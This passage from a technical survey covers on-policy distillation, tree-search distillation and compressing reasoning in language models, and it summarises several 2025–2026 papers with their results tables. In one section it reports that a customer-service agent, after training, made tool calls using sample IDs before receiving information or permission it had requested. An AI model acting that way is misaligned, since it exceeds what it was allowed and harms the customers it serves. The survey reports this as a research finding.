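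3. Run the teacher over the finished text to get its probability for each of the same tokens.
4. Adjust the student to make tokens more likely where the teacher's probability was higher than its own, and less likely where it was lower.

The score for token $x_t$, given the text before it, is

$$r_t = \log \pi_T(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\pi_\theta$ the student. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the score is −2.3. If the teacher gives it 0.9, the score is +0.6. The updated student then makes new attempts, so the training data always come from its current behaviour.

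Averaged over the student's attempts, the score is the negative of $KL(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_T)$, which researchers call the reverse KL divergence. The forward version, $KL(\pi_T \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, is the one that cloning a teacher's outputs minimises. The difference matters most when the student cannot match the teacher exactly. In this invented example, the teacher divides its probability almost equally between two good actions:

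| | Good action A | Good action B | Bad action C | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | – | – |
| Student that picks one | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.24 | 0.58 |
| Student that spreads out | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.68 |

Forward KL penalises a student for neglecting actions the teacher would take, so it favours the student that spreads out, even though that student takes the bad action a third of the time. Reverse KL favours the student that settles on one good action, because it penalises actions the teacher would rarely take. Reverse KL often suits agents better, since an agent usually needs only one good action. But it cannot teach the student an action the student never tries, so Thinking Machines Lab generally clones first.

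The company mainly tested the method on mathematics, with students that write long reasoning. It first trained Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to clone reasoning for 400,000 problems. The model then scored 60% on AIME'24, a set of competition problems. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised this to 70%. Reaching 70% by more cloning would have taken about 2 million problems, according to an extrapolation from the earlier trend.

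On that estimate, on-policy distillation used about one ninth as much computation as cloning if somebody else has already generated the cloning data, and about one thirtieth as much if the developer must generate it. Both figures cover only the improvement from 60% to 70%. Including the first stage, which both methods share, reduces the thirtyfold saving to about fourfold.

Part of the saving comes from the teacher checking a finished attempt in a single pass, because it can process all the tokens at once, whereas writing a demonstration requires a pass for each new token. The teacher's scores are also more detailed than the single right-or-wrong grade that reinforcement learning often uses. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), the developers of Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 use on-policy distillation.

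Thinking Machines Lab illustrates the scores with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student treated it as pure arithmetic and ignored the melting. The teacher gave low probabilities to the tokens that began the wrong lines of thought, but not to the wrong final answer, because it followed from the text before it. This is useful when the scores identify the original mistake, but in a long agent task it can also hide later mistakes that follow from earlier ones.

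### Search as a hint for the teacher

Thinking Machines Lab's teachers were ordinary language models without a planner. In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) used on-policy distillation to transfer the results of tree search. Their experts were MuZero-family networks, which search with a learned model of the game. They trained a separate expert for each of the board games Connect4, Domineering, a simplified Othello and Tic-Tac-Chess.

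Each game started with up to eight random moves so that the positions would vary. The expert then played both sides and ran 50 trials before every move. For each position, Molfetta and colleagues saved the chosen move, the visit distribution, value estimates and some of the branches.

They then replayed each record in the game's program and discarded it if the board or the legal moves did not match, or if the chosen move was illegal. They also removed any alternative whose moves failed to replay. For each remaining record, a program wrote a short trace about the chosen move, with at most one alternative and one reply by the opponent. The trace compares the two moves only if the search clearly preferred the chosen one, and it omits most of the 50-trial search, including all of its numbers. In one Connect4 example, the program wrote that column 4 is better than the tempting column 7 and that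 the opponent's reply in column 1 does not end the game.

The student and teacher start as the same language model, but the teacher's weights stay frozen. The student generates its own answer from a prompt containing the rules, the board and the legal moves. The teacher's prompt also includes the search trace. The teacher scores the student's answer token by token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. At test time, the student has neither a trace nor a planner.

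Molfetta and colleagues compared this on-policy training with cloning the traces directly. They also repeated it using moves and explanations from a rule-based program, without any search. The table shows win rates on 15 other games, with the percentage of legal moves in brackets. Illegal moves count as failures.

| Student | Untrained | Search, cloned | Rules, on-policy | Search, on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
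| Qwen3-4B-Base | 15.0 (65.0) | 20.0 (34.9) | 35.0 (70.1) | 45.0 (75.1) |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 45.0 (95.0) | 55.0 (95.0) | 45.0 (90.0) | 55.0 (85.0) |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 53.7 (100.0) | 16.4 (30.6) | 55.8 (100.0) | 62.7 (100.0) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0 (90.0) | 45.0 (100.0) | 50.0 (100.0) | 50.0 (100.0) |

On-policy distillation from search tripled Qwen3-4B-Base's win rate, while cloning raised it by only five percentage points. But the rule-based teacher achieved two thirds of the search teacher's improvement. The smaller model's average on six mathematics benchmarks also rose from 24.1% to 33.9% with rules and 36.6% with search. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from practice at reading positions and giving valid answers while being scored on its own text. For Llama, the search teacher gave no improvement over the rule-based one.

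Molfetta and colleagues also never state the number of test games. Most of the win rates are multiples of 5%, as they would be if each model had played 20 games. If so, Qwen3-4B-Base won 3 games before training, 7 after learning from rules and 9 after learning from search. The difference between rules and search would be two games, and even the rise from 3 wins to 9 would not be statistically significant (Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.08). The scores are also inconsistent. A second measure gives half a point for a draw, so it can't be lower than the win rate on the same games, but for the search-trained Qwen3-4B-Base it is 39.9%, while the win rate is 45%. The test games also include Othello on a 6×6 board, which is hardly new to a student trained on simplified Othello.

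Cloning did the most harm to the 8-billion-parameter model with thinking on, whose share of legal moves fell from 100% to 30.6%. Much of the drop in its win rate may therefore come from invalid answers rather than worse strategy. The cloning runs also used a learning rate four times that of the on-policy runs, so the two differed in more than the source of the attempts.

The direction of the KL divergence mattered a great deal. Molfetta and colleagues describe their loss as forward KL, but according to their list of settings, the main experiments used a blend of forward and reverse KL. In a separate comparison on mathematics, the blend scored 31.9%, compared with 4.0% for forward KL alone.

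This method corrects only part of the mismatch between training and use. The answers are the student's own, but every board position comes from the expert's games after the random opening. A student that plays badly for ten moves still ends up in positions it never trained on. DAgger would have run the search on those positions too.

### Long tasks and wasted turns

An agent's attempt can include dozens of turns, and an early action affects what the agent sees afterwards. *TurnOPD* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined which turns contribute to learning when the teacher scores all of them. The teachers were models already trained on the same tasks by reinforcement learning.

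On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, the first three turns accounted for nearly half of the training loss, while the deepest third of the turns contributed 3.6% to 4.5%. Only about a fifth of attempts reached those later turns, and the student and teacher also disagreed less on them.

Low disagreement late in an attempt does not mean that the student has learned to act well. On ALFWorld, failed attempts often showed *less* disagreement than successful ones, especially in later turns. Zhou and colleagues' explanation is that a failing student often gets stuck in a loop. Once the text contains several repetitions of the same useless action, both models predict another repetition, and the teacher no longer objects. They express this as a bound:

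$$KL(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_T) \leq (1-\lambda)\, KL(\pi_\theta^{\text{free}} \,\|\, \pi_T^{\text{free}})$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of the next-token probability that the preceding text fixes for both models, and the "free" distributions cover the rest. If $\lambda$ is 0.9, the measured disagreement between the models is at most a tenth of the disagreement between their free distributions.

TurnOPD changes ordinary on-policy distillation in two ways. It stops attempts early, at a depth estimated from periodic full-length runs to include at least 80% of successful attempts. It also shifts the loss during training from weighting every token equally to weighting every turn equally, so that short late turns count for more. The table compares the two methods after 100 training steps.

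| Task and student size | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, TurnOPD | Teacher | Hours, ordinary | Hours, TurnOPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.7B | 83.0% | 86.3% | 90.8% | 4.42 | 1.93 |
| ALFWorld, 4B | 91.8% | 92.2% | 90.8% | 2.86 | 2.16 |
| WebShop, 1.7B | 81.7% | 82.8% | 84.5% | 1.57 | 1.24 |
| Multi-Hop Search, 2B | 47.8% | 47.2% | 59.0% | 4.45 | 2.94 |

The time savings are clear, but accuracy rose noticeably only for the smallest ALFWorld student. For that student, stopping early accounted for most of the time saved and left accuracy almost unchanged at 82.8%. Reweighting the turns without stopping early raised accuracy to 85.1%. The student could therefore learn something useful from the late turns, even though ordinary training mostly wasted the time spent on them.

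### Changed habits on other tasks

Training on the student's own attempts can also change how the student behaves on tasks outside the training set. In *Agentic On-Policy Distillation Implicitly Reshapes LLMs' ReAct Patterns*, Kong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on one type of task and tested it on others. Training on ALFWorld reduced its success on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations, from 41.5% to 6.6%.

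An agent doing a household task learns about the world by acting, but a customer-service agent sometimes has to ask a question and wait for the answer. After training on household tasks, the student would ask for a customer's ID and, in the same turn, look up an account with a sample ID from the tool's documentation. In 55.8% of its conversations, it made at least one tool call that depended on information or permission it had requested but not yet received, compared with 0.5% before training. The teacher rarely combined questions and calls in this way on τ²-bench, so the student had not simply copied the habit.

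Other transfers had useful or mixed results. Training on mathematics with a code interpreter raised the student's ALFWorld success rate from 12.9% to 40.2%. Training on mathematics without tools raised its accuracy from 16.7% to 38.0% on problems where a code interpreter was available, but the share of attempts in which it tried to use the interpreter fell from 70.4% to 14.4%.

Adding customer-service tasks and a suitable teacher to the household training solved the τ²-bench problem, with success rates of 68.9% there and 83.4% on ALFWorld. This works only if the developer knows in advance which other tasks matter. Kong and colleagues also tried a remedy that needs no extra tasks. They excluded the 5% of the student's tokens whose probability under the teacher had fallen by the largest proportion during the teacher's own household training. After a short training run, success on τ²-bench was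 29.9%, against 11.5% with all tokens included. This was still well below the untrained model's score, and the student learned less about household tasks than it did under several other ways of selecting tokens.

### Teachers that return only text

On-policy distillation needs the teacher's probability for each token the student wrote, which the providers of the strongest models generally do not supply. *Teaching Agents in Their Own Style* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) replaces these probabilities with written corrections. In its method, WebKD, the student first learns to imitate successful attempts by the teacher, GPT-5.5. The student then attempts the training tasks, and for each failure the teacher identifies the first wrong step. The teacher rewrites the student's reasoning, plan, notes and action from that step onward.

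Because the corrected actions are never carried out, each correction responds to a page that the student reached itself, as in DAgger. The teacher also sees three samples of the student's writing and must match their style. Otherwise, much of the training would teach the student to imitate the teacher's wording instead of its decisions. Training gives more weight to sentences that make the corrected action more likely, and a penalty keeps the student's reasoning close to what it would have written before.

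Ishmam and Marino tested web agents on TimeWarp, a benchmark of websites in designs from different periods. The table gives success rates on the design used in training. In the takeover method, the teacher finishes the student's attempt.

| Student | Cloning, with reasoning | Reinforcement learning | Takeover | WebKD | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 29.8% | 30.4% | 25.6% | 41.1% | 70.9% |
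| Qwen 3.5 9B | 25.2% | 26.5% | 25.0% | 34.6% | 70.9% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 29.4% | 20.7% | 34.3% | 39.8% | 70.9% |

WebKD was the best method for all three students, but it closed only about a quarter of the gap between cloning and the teacher. The style of the corrections made a large difference. With corrections in the teacher's style, the smallest Qwen student scored 33.0% instead of 41.1%. When the student corrected its own failures, it scored 24.3%, worse than with cloning alone. On live websites, every method scored below 8%.

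### The price of the teacher's advice

All of these methods require access to the teacher while the student is learning. A cloning dataset can train any number of students, but advice on one student's mistakes may do little for a student that makes different ones. As the student improves, it also reaches new situations that need new advice.

The computation required depends on the kind of teacher. In Thinking Machines Lab's mathematics test, scoring took about half of the computation in the on-policy stage. WebKD needs one call to GPT-5.5 to find the first mistake and another for every step from that one on. If an attempt has 30 steps and the teacher places the mistake at step 5, that makes 27 calls. Human annotators checked 200 failures and found that the teacher usually places the first mistake too early, which avoids training on fatal steps but adds calls.

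A planner uses the most compute of any teacher. The small search for the duplicate order took 40 model calls to choose one action. If a student makes 1,000 attempts of 15 steps each, labelling every step this way takes 600,000 calls, and the next round of DAgger needs a new set. The planner must also be able to start from whatever state the student reached, which is easy in a board game but often impossible on a live website.

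Molfetta and colleagues avoid most of this computation by searching each position once and saving the trace. The teacher copy can then use that trace to score any number of answers about the position. This works because the positions are fixed in advance, which also means the student gets no advice on positions it reaches through its own bad moves.

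## Repeating search and training in language models

The teachers in the previous section mostly stayed fixed while their students improved. In expert iteration, the teacher improves too, because each new student guides the next search. Researchers have tried to repeat this loop with language models since 2023, but the gains so far are small compared with those in Go and chess.

### From moves to sentences

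An empty 9×9 Hex board has 81 legal moves, and a program can list them all. A language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of typically more than 30,000, so even a ten-token sentence has more possible forms than any planner could list. Planners for language models therefore usually treat a whole sentence or reasoning step as one action. They sample a few candidate steps from the model and search among those, so they can't choose a step that the model didn't generate. Longer steps make the search tree shallower but increase the number of possible steps at each node.

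Unfinished text is also harder to judge than a board position. AlphaGo Zero learned its value estimates from finished games, each with a clear winner. A value model for mathematics has to estimate from a partial solution whether the final answer will be correct. Its training labels are noisy because a sound partial solution can end in a mistake and a flawed one can still reach the right answer.

Mathematics has an exact simulator because the next state is the old text with the new step added, whereas a web agent's next state depends on the website. This is probably why most of the experiments below use mathematics and puzzles, and their results may not carry over to agents.

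### Early attempts

Wan, Feng and colleagues introduced an AlphaZero-like tree search for language models in 2023. A learned value model guided the search, which ran 5 to 15 trials and used about 500 tokens. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the search substantially outperformed standard ways of generating an answer at that scale.

Agent Q, a 2024 method for web agents, trained on comparisons between actions. Its search gave a value to each action it tried on a page $s$, and the developers paired a better action $a^+$ with a worse one $a^-$. Training on such preference pairs minimises

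$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a^+ \mid s)}{\pi_0(a^+ \mid s)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a^- \mid s)}{\pi_0(a^- \mid s)}\right)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model before training, $\sigma$ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss responds to changes from $\pi_0$. The loss falls as the student comes to favour the better action more than $\pi_0$ did. In the duplicate-order example, one pair could be searching the help pages (value 0.87) and messaging the seller (0.20).

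In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported a failed attempt at the full loop. Its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reasoning model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and lists MCTS among the methods that had not worked. The developers had split answers into steps, searched for correct answers with the help of a value model, trained both models on the results and repeated the process. They give two reasons for the failure:

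- *The search space.* Text has exponentially more continuations than a chess position. The developers limited how far each node could expand, but the model could then get stuck in a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves.
- *The value model.* It guides every step of the search, so its errors directly lower the quality of the text. The developers found it hard to train one that could judge individual steps, and without a better value model the next round of search was no stronger.

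They still thought that MCTS could improve answers at inference time if a good value model already existed, but they could not get the model to improve repeatedly from its own searches.

### The selection rule

A later objection puts the blame on how DeepSeek's search chose its branches. Ayush Tambde, in *Applying Tree Search Techniques to Language Models*, credits the writer Finbarr Timbers with the argument that DeepSeek should have used PUCT, the rule in AlphaZero, instead of UCT. PUCT scores an action as

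$$PUCT(a) = Q(a) + c\,\pi(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + n(a)}$$

where $Q(a)$ is the action's mean value, $\pi(a)$ the probability that the policy gives it, $n(a)$ its number of trials, $N$ the number at its parent and $c$ a constant. Suppose that $c = 1$ and the parent has had 100 trials. An action with probability 0.5 and 10 trials has a bonus of 0.45, while an untried action with probability 0.01 has a bonus of only 0.10. UCT gives any untried action an infinite bonus, so with 24 candidates at a node, it spends the first 24 trials there on trying each one once.

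The objection is reasonable but probably explains only part of the failure. The policy samples the candidate steps, so unlikely steps seldom enter the tree under either rule. PUCT also doesn't improve a poor value model, and Ugadiarov and colleagues found that PUCT search has its own problems when the search gets large.

### When more search lowers accuracy

They tested the AlphaZero-like search with Llama2-7B, a 2023 model, on GSM8K, which contains school math problems, and Game24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. They then replaced PUCT at the root of the tree with Sequential Halving, which divides the trials equally among rounds and drops the weaker half of the candidates after each round. With 8 candidates and 24 trials, each candidate gets one trial in the first round, the best four get two more each, and the best two get four more each. Their full method, ReSCALE,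 also adds random noise to the initial ranking of candidates.

The table compares both searches with best-of-N, which samples $N$ complete answers and uses the value model to choose one. The tree-search scores are averages over several settings.

| Method | GSM8K tokens | GSM8K accuracy | Game24 tokens | Game24 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUCT, small | 500–2,000 | 56.0% | 200–2,000 | 74.4% |
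| PUCT, medium | 6,000–8,000 | 56.7% | 2,000–4,000 | 84.3% |
| PUCT, large | 16,000–18,000 | 53.6% | 4,000–6,000 | 82.9% |
| ReSCALE, small | 500–2,000 | 55.1% | 200–2,000 | 71.6% |
| ReSCALE, medium | 6,000–8,000 | 57.9% | 2,000–4,000 | 83.4% |
| ReSCALE, large | 16,000–18,000 | 58.4% | 4,000–6,000 | 85.3% |
| Best of 32 | 3,500 | 53.4% | 2,500 | 54.1% |

On GSM8K, the largest PUCT search did worse than the smallest one and no better than best-of-N, which used about a fifth as many tokens. Ugadiarov and colleagues examined its wrong answers and found that the search had run most of its trials on a few candidates and too few on better ones. Sequential Halving prevents this at the root of the search tree, and removing it from ReSCALE cut accuracy on GSM8K by 4.7 percentage points. The decline on Game24 is small enough to be due to chance. Even a small tree search beat best-of-N by a wide margin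 there, probably because an early choice of numbers can rule out a solution and a search can abandon that choice.

Ugadiarov and colleagues did not train a student on these searches. But on GSM8K, the largest PUCT search would have used about ten times as many tokens as the smallest and given the student worse answers to copy.

### Counting ideas instead of sentences

Search can also waste trials on different wordings of one idea. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an algebra problem. Branches A and B use the same substitution in different words, while branch C uses another identity. After eight trials of A and one each of B and C, UCT gives B and C the same count, although the search has explored B's idea nine times and C's only once.

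Their method estimates how often the search has visited similar steps. At each visit, it draws a list of random coin flips (+1 or −1) and trains a small addition to the language model to predict them from the model's internal representation of the text. The best prediction for each position in the list is the average of the flips drawn there so far. After $n$ visits, the expected square of that average is $1/n$, so the inverse of the squared prediction estimates the number of visits. Similar text has similar representations, so a visit to one step also raises the estimated count for similar steps.

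Zhang and colleagues also prove that if every inferior strategy has $m$ equivalent wordings, long-run regret, the measure used in the bandit experiments, is $m$ times as high with separate counts as with shared ones. The proof assumes that the groups of equivalent wordings are known exactly, but the method has to estimate them.

Using learned counts in both the training search and the test-time search raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 4.96 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and 4.37 for Qwen3-4B, compared with using standard MCTS for both. When Zhang and colleagues kept the newly trained model and changed only the counts in the test-time search, the differences were 3.79 and 2.71 points, which leaves about 1.2 and 1.7 points for the change in training. Most of the benefit therefore came from better search at test time, which a fast policy does not use.

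### Reinforcement learning as distilled sampling

Ordinary reinforcement learning for language models, the usual alternative to tree search, already resembles expert iteration. The model learns from its own scored answers, and the improved model then generates the next round, as Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of his book on post-training.

Suppose a model solves a problem on 5% of its attempts. Given 16 attempts, the chance that at least one is right is

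$$1 - 0.95^{16} \approx 0.56$$

Sampling 16 answers and using a reliable checker to pick a correct one is a simple planner that raises success from 5% to 56%. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used algorithm, trains on such groups by comparing each answer's reward with the group's average. If one attempt in 16 earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the average is 0.06, so the correct attempt gets a score of +0.94 and each wrong one gets −0.06 (GRPO often rescales these scores). Training then makes the tokens of the correct attempt more likely. Over many rounds, the model learns to solve in one attempt problems that used to take many.

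A tree search can serve as a teacher only if it chooses better than the policy does alone, since otherwise there is no improvement to distill. To be worth using, it should also beat repeated sampling with the same computation, which it often doesn't. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi tested a search guided by a process reward model, which scores each reasoning step, on 23 mathematics problems and found that it did not beat best-of-N. The blog post *i spent 048 to find out when mcts actually works* (2026) attributes this to the reward model becoming less reliable at greater depth.

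Search needs a reliable evaluator. *When is tree search useful for LLM planning* compares search with a simple ranking of finished answers, on mathematics and on writing database queries. Search did significantly better only when the evaluator was right at least 90% of the time. Letting the model's own samples vote is a poor substitute. For one problem in the blog post, all eight samples were wrong and the vote picked the most common mistake. Voting also penalises unusual solutions, which search is meant to explore.

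Search has the clearest advantage when complete attempts almost never succeed but the planner can detect partial progress. Suppose a task has four steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time. An attempt then succeeds once in 10,000 tries on average. In nearly every group of 16 attempts, all of them fail, so their rewards are equal and give GRPO no training signal. If a checker could confirm each step as soon as the model wrote it, a search would need about ten tries per step, or 40 in total. A checker that often approved wrong steps would lose most of this advantage.

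### Searching only the hard problems

DeepSearch applies tree search to problems like these. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSearch*, started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already been through 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning. They first let the model try each mathematics problem four times, and typically kept only the problems on which all four attempts failed. One round of training then works as follows:

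1. MCTS looks for a correct solution to each remaining problem, using a checker for final answers.
2. If a batch of new paths contains no correct one, the search selects the wrong path in which the model was most confident, so that training can discourage it.
3. The method assigns a value to every step in the tree and trains the model on those values.
4. The updated model tries the problems again, and those it can now solve leave the training set. If it still fails on a problem that the search solved, the method stores the solution for later rounds instead of searching again.

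In step 3, the tree gives more detailed information than separate attempts do. Suppose two solutions share their first two steps and then split. After two more steps, one reaches the right answer, worth +1, and the other reaches a wrong answer, worth −1. DeepSearch gives more weight to steps near the end and protects any step that lies on a correct path.

| Step | Value, correct path | Value, wrong path |
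|---|---|---|
| 1 (shared) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 (shared) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.75 |
| 4 (final answer) | 1 | −1 |

The method then slightly compresses the values of the intermediate steps and subtracts the average final reward, which is zero here. Training on final answers alone would penalise all four steps of the wrong attempt, including the two that were sound. If DeepSearch gave every step its path's final reward, its training rule would reduce to DAPO, a variant of GRPO.

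Wu and colleagues compared DeepSearch with more ordinary reinforcement learning, starting both from the same model. They averaged accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks, on which the student wrote out its reasoning but did not use external search.

| Further training | GPU hours | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 61.70% |
| Ordinary, 325 steps | 326 | 61.78% |
| Ordinary, 785 steps | 789 | 62.08% |
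| Ordinary, 1,875 steps | 1,883 | 62.02% |
| DeepSearch, 50 steps | 330 | 62.95% |

With about the same computing time, DeepSearch gained 1.25 percentage points and ordinary training gained 0.08. This is good evidence that search can help after ordinary training has levelled off, though the improvement is small. Wu and colleagues report that DeepSearch used 5.7 times fewer GPU hours than the longest run, but the 785-step run was slightly more accurate than the longest run and took only 2.4 times as long as DeepSearch. They also claim a 72-fold reduction from the 24,000 GPU hours used to train the starting model, but DeepSearch needed that training too.

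Adding tree search did not improve accuracy by itself. The first version, which used plain MCTS with a simpler rule for updating values, lowered accuracy from 61.70% to 60.27%. The new update rule raised accuracy to 61.38% when every step got its path's final reward and to 61.85% when each step got its own value. Subtracting the average reward brought it to 62.32%.

The last improvement, to 62.95%, came from changing how the search picks the next node to expand. DeepSearch compares all the unexpanded nodes in the tree at once instead of working down from the root. On 1,200 very hard problems, this raised the average reward of the search's paths from −0.82 to −0.65. Since rewards are −1 or +1, the share of correct paths rose from about 9% to 17.5%. Such a search takes nearly 190 iterations per problem, so it would be useful to know how many of the same problems plain sampling could solve with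 as much computation.

### Tambde's Countdown experiment

In *Tree Search Distillation for Language Models Using PPO*, Tambde (2026) tried the loop on a small scale with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. He began with GSM8K, but tree search and GRPO gave nearly the same results, so he switched to four-number Countdown puzzles, where trying different combinations matters more. The figures here come from a Korean summary of his post, *PPO를 활용한 언어 모델의 Tree Search Distillation*.

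Each node in Tambde's tree is a complete reasoning step, because branching at single tokens would have used up trials on choices between words such as "but" and "however". Several searches explore the same tree in parallel, and each temporarily lowers the value of the path it is on so that the others take different paths. The searches choose branches using PUCT, with value estimates from a small network attached to the language model. Tambde then trained the model on the paths the search had found, using PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy.

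Rewarding only exact answers made training unstable, so he gave partial credit for an answer $p$ close to the target $t$:

$$r = 1 - 2\min\left(\frac{|t - p|}{t},\, 1\right)$$

For a target of 20, an answer of 20 earns 1, 18 earns 0.8 and 40 earns −1. The tests counted only exact answers, and the scores are averages over 16 attempts per puzzle. CISPO, the reinforcement-learning baseline, also trains on sampled answers.

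| Method | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Before training | 3.1% |
| Best-of-N | 7.7% |
| CISPO | 8.4% |
| Distilled tree search | 11.3% |

Tested without search, the distilled model improved by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 5.3 for CISPO. However, the methods did not get equal computation during training. In a discussion of the post, Tambde confirmed that MCTS used more computation per training sample than GRPO. The post also does not compare MCTS itself with best-of-N at the same budget, which a reader asked about. Some of the advantage over CISPO may therefore come from extra sampling rather than from tree search.

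All the scores are low, which the summary attributes to the model's size. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Gandhi and colleagues' much smaller student solved about half of its four-number puzzles after cloning search traces. However, that student had far more training puzzles than most such experiments use, and the two test sets may differ in difficulty.

### Small networks as explorers

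The language model does not have to do the exploring. In SCOUT, which Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe in *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience*, small neural networks learn a task first and a language model then learns from them. The tasks include Sokoban, Sudoku, sliding across a frozen lake, the number game 2048 and a 2×2 Rubik's Cube. The method has three stages:

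1. Small networks, called scouts, learn each task by trial and error with standard reinforcement learning. They see only the symbols on the grid and choose from a short list of actions, so each attempt costs far less than one by a language model.
2. A program turns the best scout's games into text conversations with an empty reasoning block before each action. The language model learns to imitate the actions.
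3. The language model practises the tasks itself with PPO, and training now encourages it to write reasoning before it acts.

SCOUT distills the result of long practice rather than a planner's decisions, because its scouts do not look ahead through a tree. But it addresses the same problem, which is that a language model has little to learn from when it starts with almost no successes.

Imitation alone gave the language models average scores above 0.6 out of 1, lower than the scouts' own. Reinforcement learning then added nearly 0.2, and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model finished at 0.86. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model with no special training on these games, scored 0.60. The Qwen model's Sudoku score rose from 0 to 0.29 with imitation and to 0.97 with reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues suggest that imitation had taught the model the rules but not how to plan ahead. The whole process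 took about 60% fewer GPU hours than training without scouts.

The distilled model in stage 3 was already good enough to succeed on some of its attempts, which gave reinforcement learning successful behavior to strengthen. Search plays the same role in DeepSearch by supplying correct solutions to problems the model cannot yet solve.

SCOUT requires a fast simulator, a short list of possible actions, and a task that a small network can learn from symbols alone. This network, the scout, can practise on a Sokoban grid but can't read text such as a help page about duplicate orders.

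## Shortening or removing the reasoning

A student that runs without a planner can still write thousands of tokens before it acts, as Kopiczko and colleagues' action-only student did on the first turn of each task. Developers have shortened this text by training on traces that contain less reasoning and by rewarding shorter outputs. They have also moved the reasoning into the network's internal activations or into ordinary program code. Most of these changes reduce accuracy somewhat.

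### Dropping parts of the search trace

Su, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Dualformer*, trained small transformers on the same kind of $A^*$ traces that Lehnert and colleagues had used, but removed part of the trace from many examples. Each line records either the discovery or the expansion of a position, along with its costs. There are four levels of removal:

1. Remove every line for an expanded position.
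2. Also remove the costs.
3. Also remove 30% of the remaining lines at random.
4. Remove the whole trace and leave only the route.

Each time an example comes up in training, the program picks a level at random. For mazes, it kept the full trace 45% of the time, used each of the first three levels a sixth of the time, and used the fourth 5% of the time. The loss is still ordinary next-token prediction. After training, the user can choose whether the model writes a trace or goes straight to the route by supplying the first output token. Without that token, the model may do either.

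The table shows results on 1,000 new 30×30 mazes, with 64 sampled routes per maze.

| Model | Trace tokens | At least one route optimal | At least three optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on solutions only | 0 | 30.0% | 26.0% |
| Dualformer, no trace | 0 | 80.0% | 66.0% |
| Dualformer, free choice | 617 | 96.6% | 92.1% |
| Dualformer, with trace | 854 | 97.6% | 93.2% |
| Trained on full traces | 1,538 | 93.3% | 82.4% |

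Dualformer closed 79% of the gap between the solution-only model and the full-trace model without writing any reasoning. Only 5% of its training examples had no trace, so it must have learned something from the traces that it could use without writing them. The partial traces also helped, since models trained on only full and empty traces did worse both with and without written reasoning.

These scores overstate how well a fast policy would do in practice, because it usually gets one attempt instead of 64. Su and colleagues also report an average quality per route, which is 0.906 for Dualformer without a trace. This can't be an average over all 64 samples, because fewer than three samples reached the goal in 14% of the mazes, which would cap such an average at about 0.86. The single-attempt success rate is therefore unknown.

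A model trained on 20×20 mazes with walls in 30% to 50% of the cells also solved none of the test mazes with 10% or 20% walls, although these should be easier. Su and colleagues suspect that the shorter descriptions of sparse mazes caused the failure. When they applied the idea to language models by dropping random steps from worked mathematics solutions, the gains were small. Llama-3-8B's score rose from 19.7% to 20.5% when it wrote out its steps and from 13.1% to 13.8% when it did not.

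### Removing the steps gradually

Dualformer sees short and long traces in random order. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, instead start with complete reasoning and remove it a little at a time, a method they call stepwise internalisation. To multiply 12 by 34, a model first learns to write the partial products 48 and 360 and then the answer, 408. Training then deletes the first token of the working, and the model practises until it can do without it. The deletions continue until only the answer is left. With $s$ of the $m$ reasoning tokens $z$ removed, the loss for question $x$ and answer $y$ is

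$$-\log p_\theta(y, z_{s+1}, \ldots, z_m \mid x)$$

Each deletion changed the loss abruptly, which made training unstable. Deng and colleagues therefore reset the optimiser's running statistics after each deletion and occasionally removed a few extra tokens in advance. Deleting tokens twice as fast gave worse results.

With stepwise internalisation, GPT-2 Small, a 117-million-parameter model, multiplied nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy and no written steps, about 11 times as fast as when it wrote the steps out. The same model trained only on answers scored 0%. An earlier method, from *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), trained a second network to predict the teacher's internal activations. It scored 10% on five-digit numbers, compared with 95% for stepwise internalisation.

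Results varied much more on GSM8K's school math problems. The last column shows what share of the gain from writing out steps the model kept when it answered without writing them.

| Model | Answers only | Internalised | Written steps | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 13% | 30% | 41% | 61% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 17% | 35% | 44% | 67% |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 28% | 31% | 74% | 7% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 51% | 68% | 43% |

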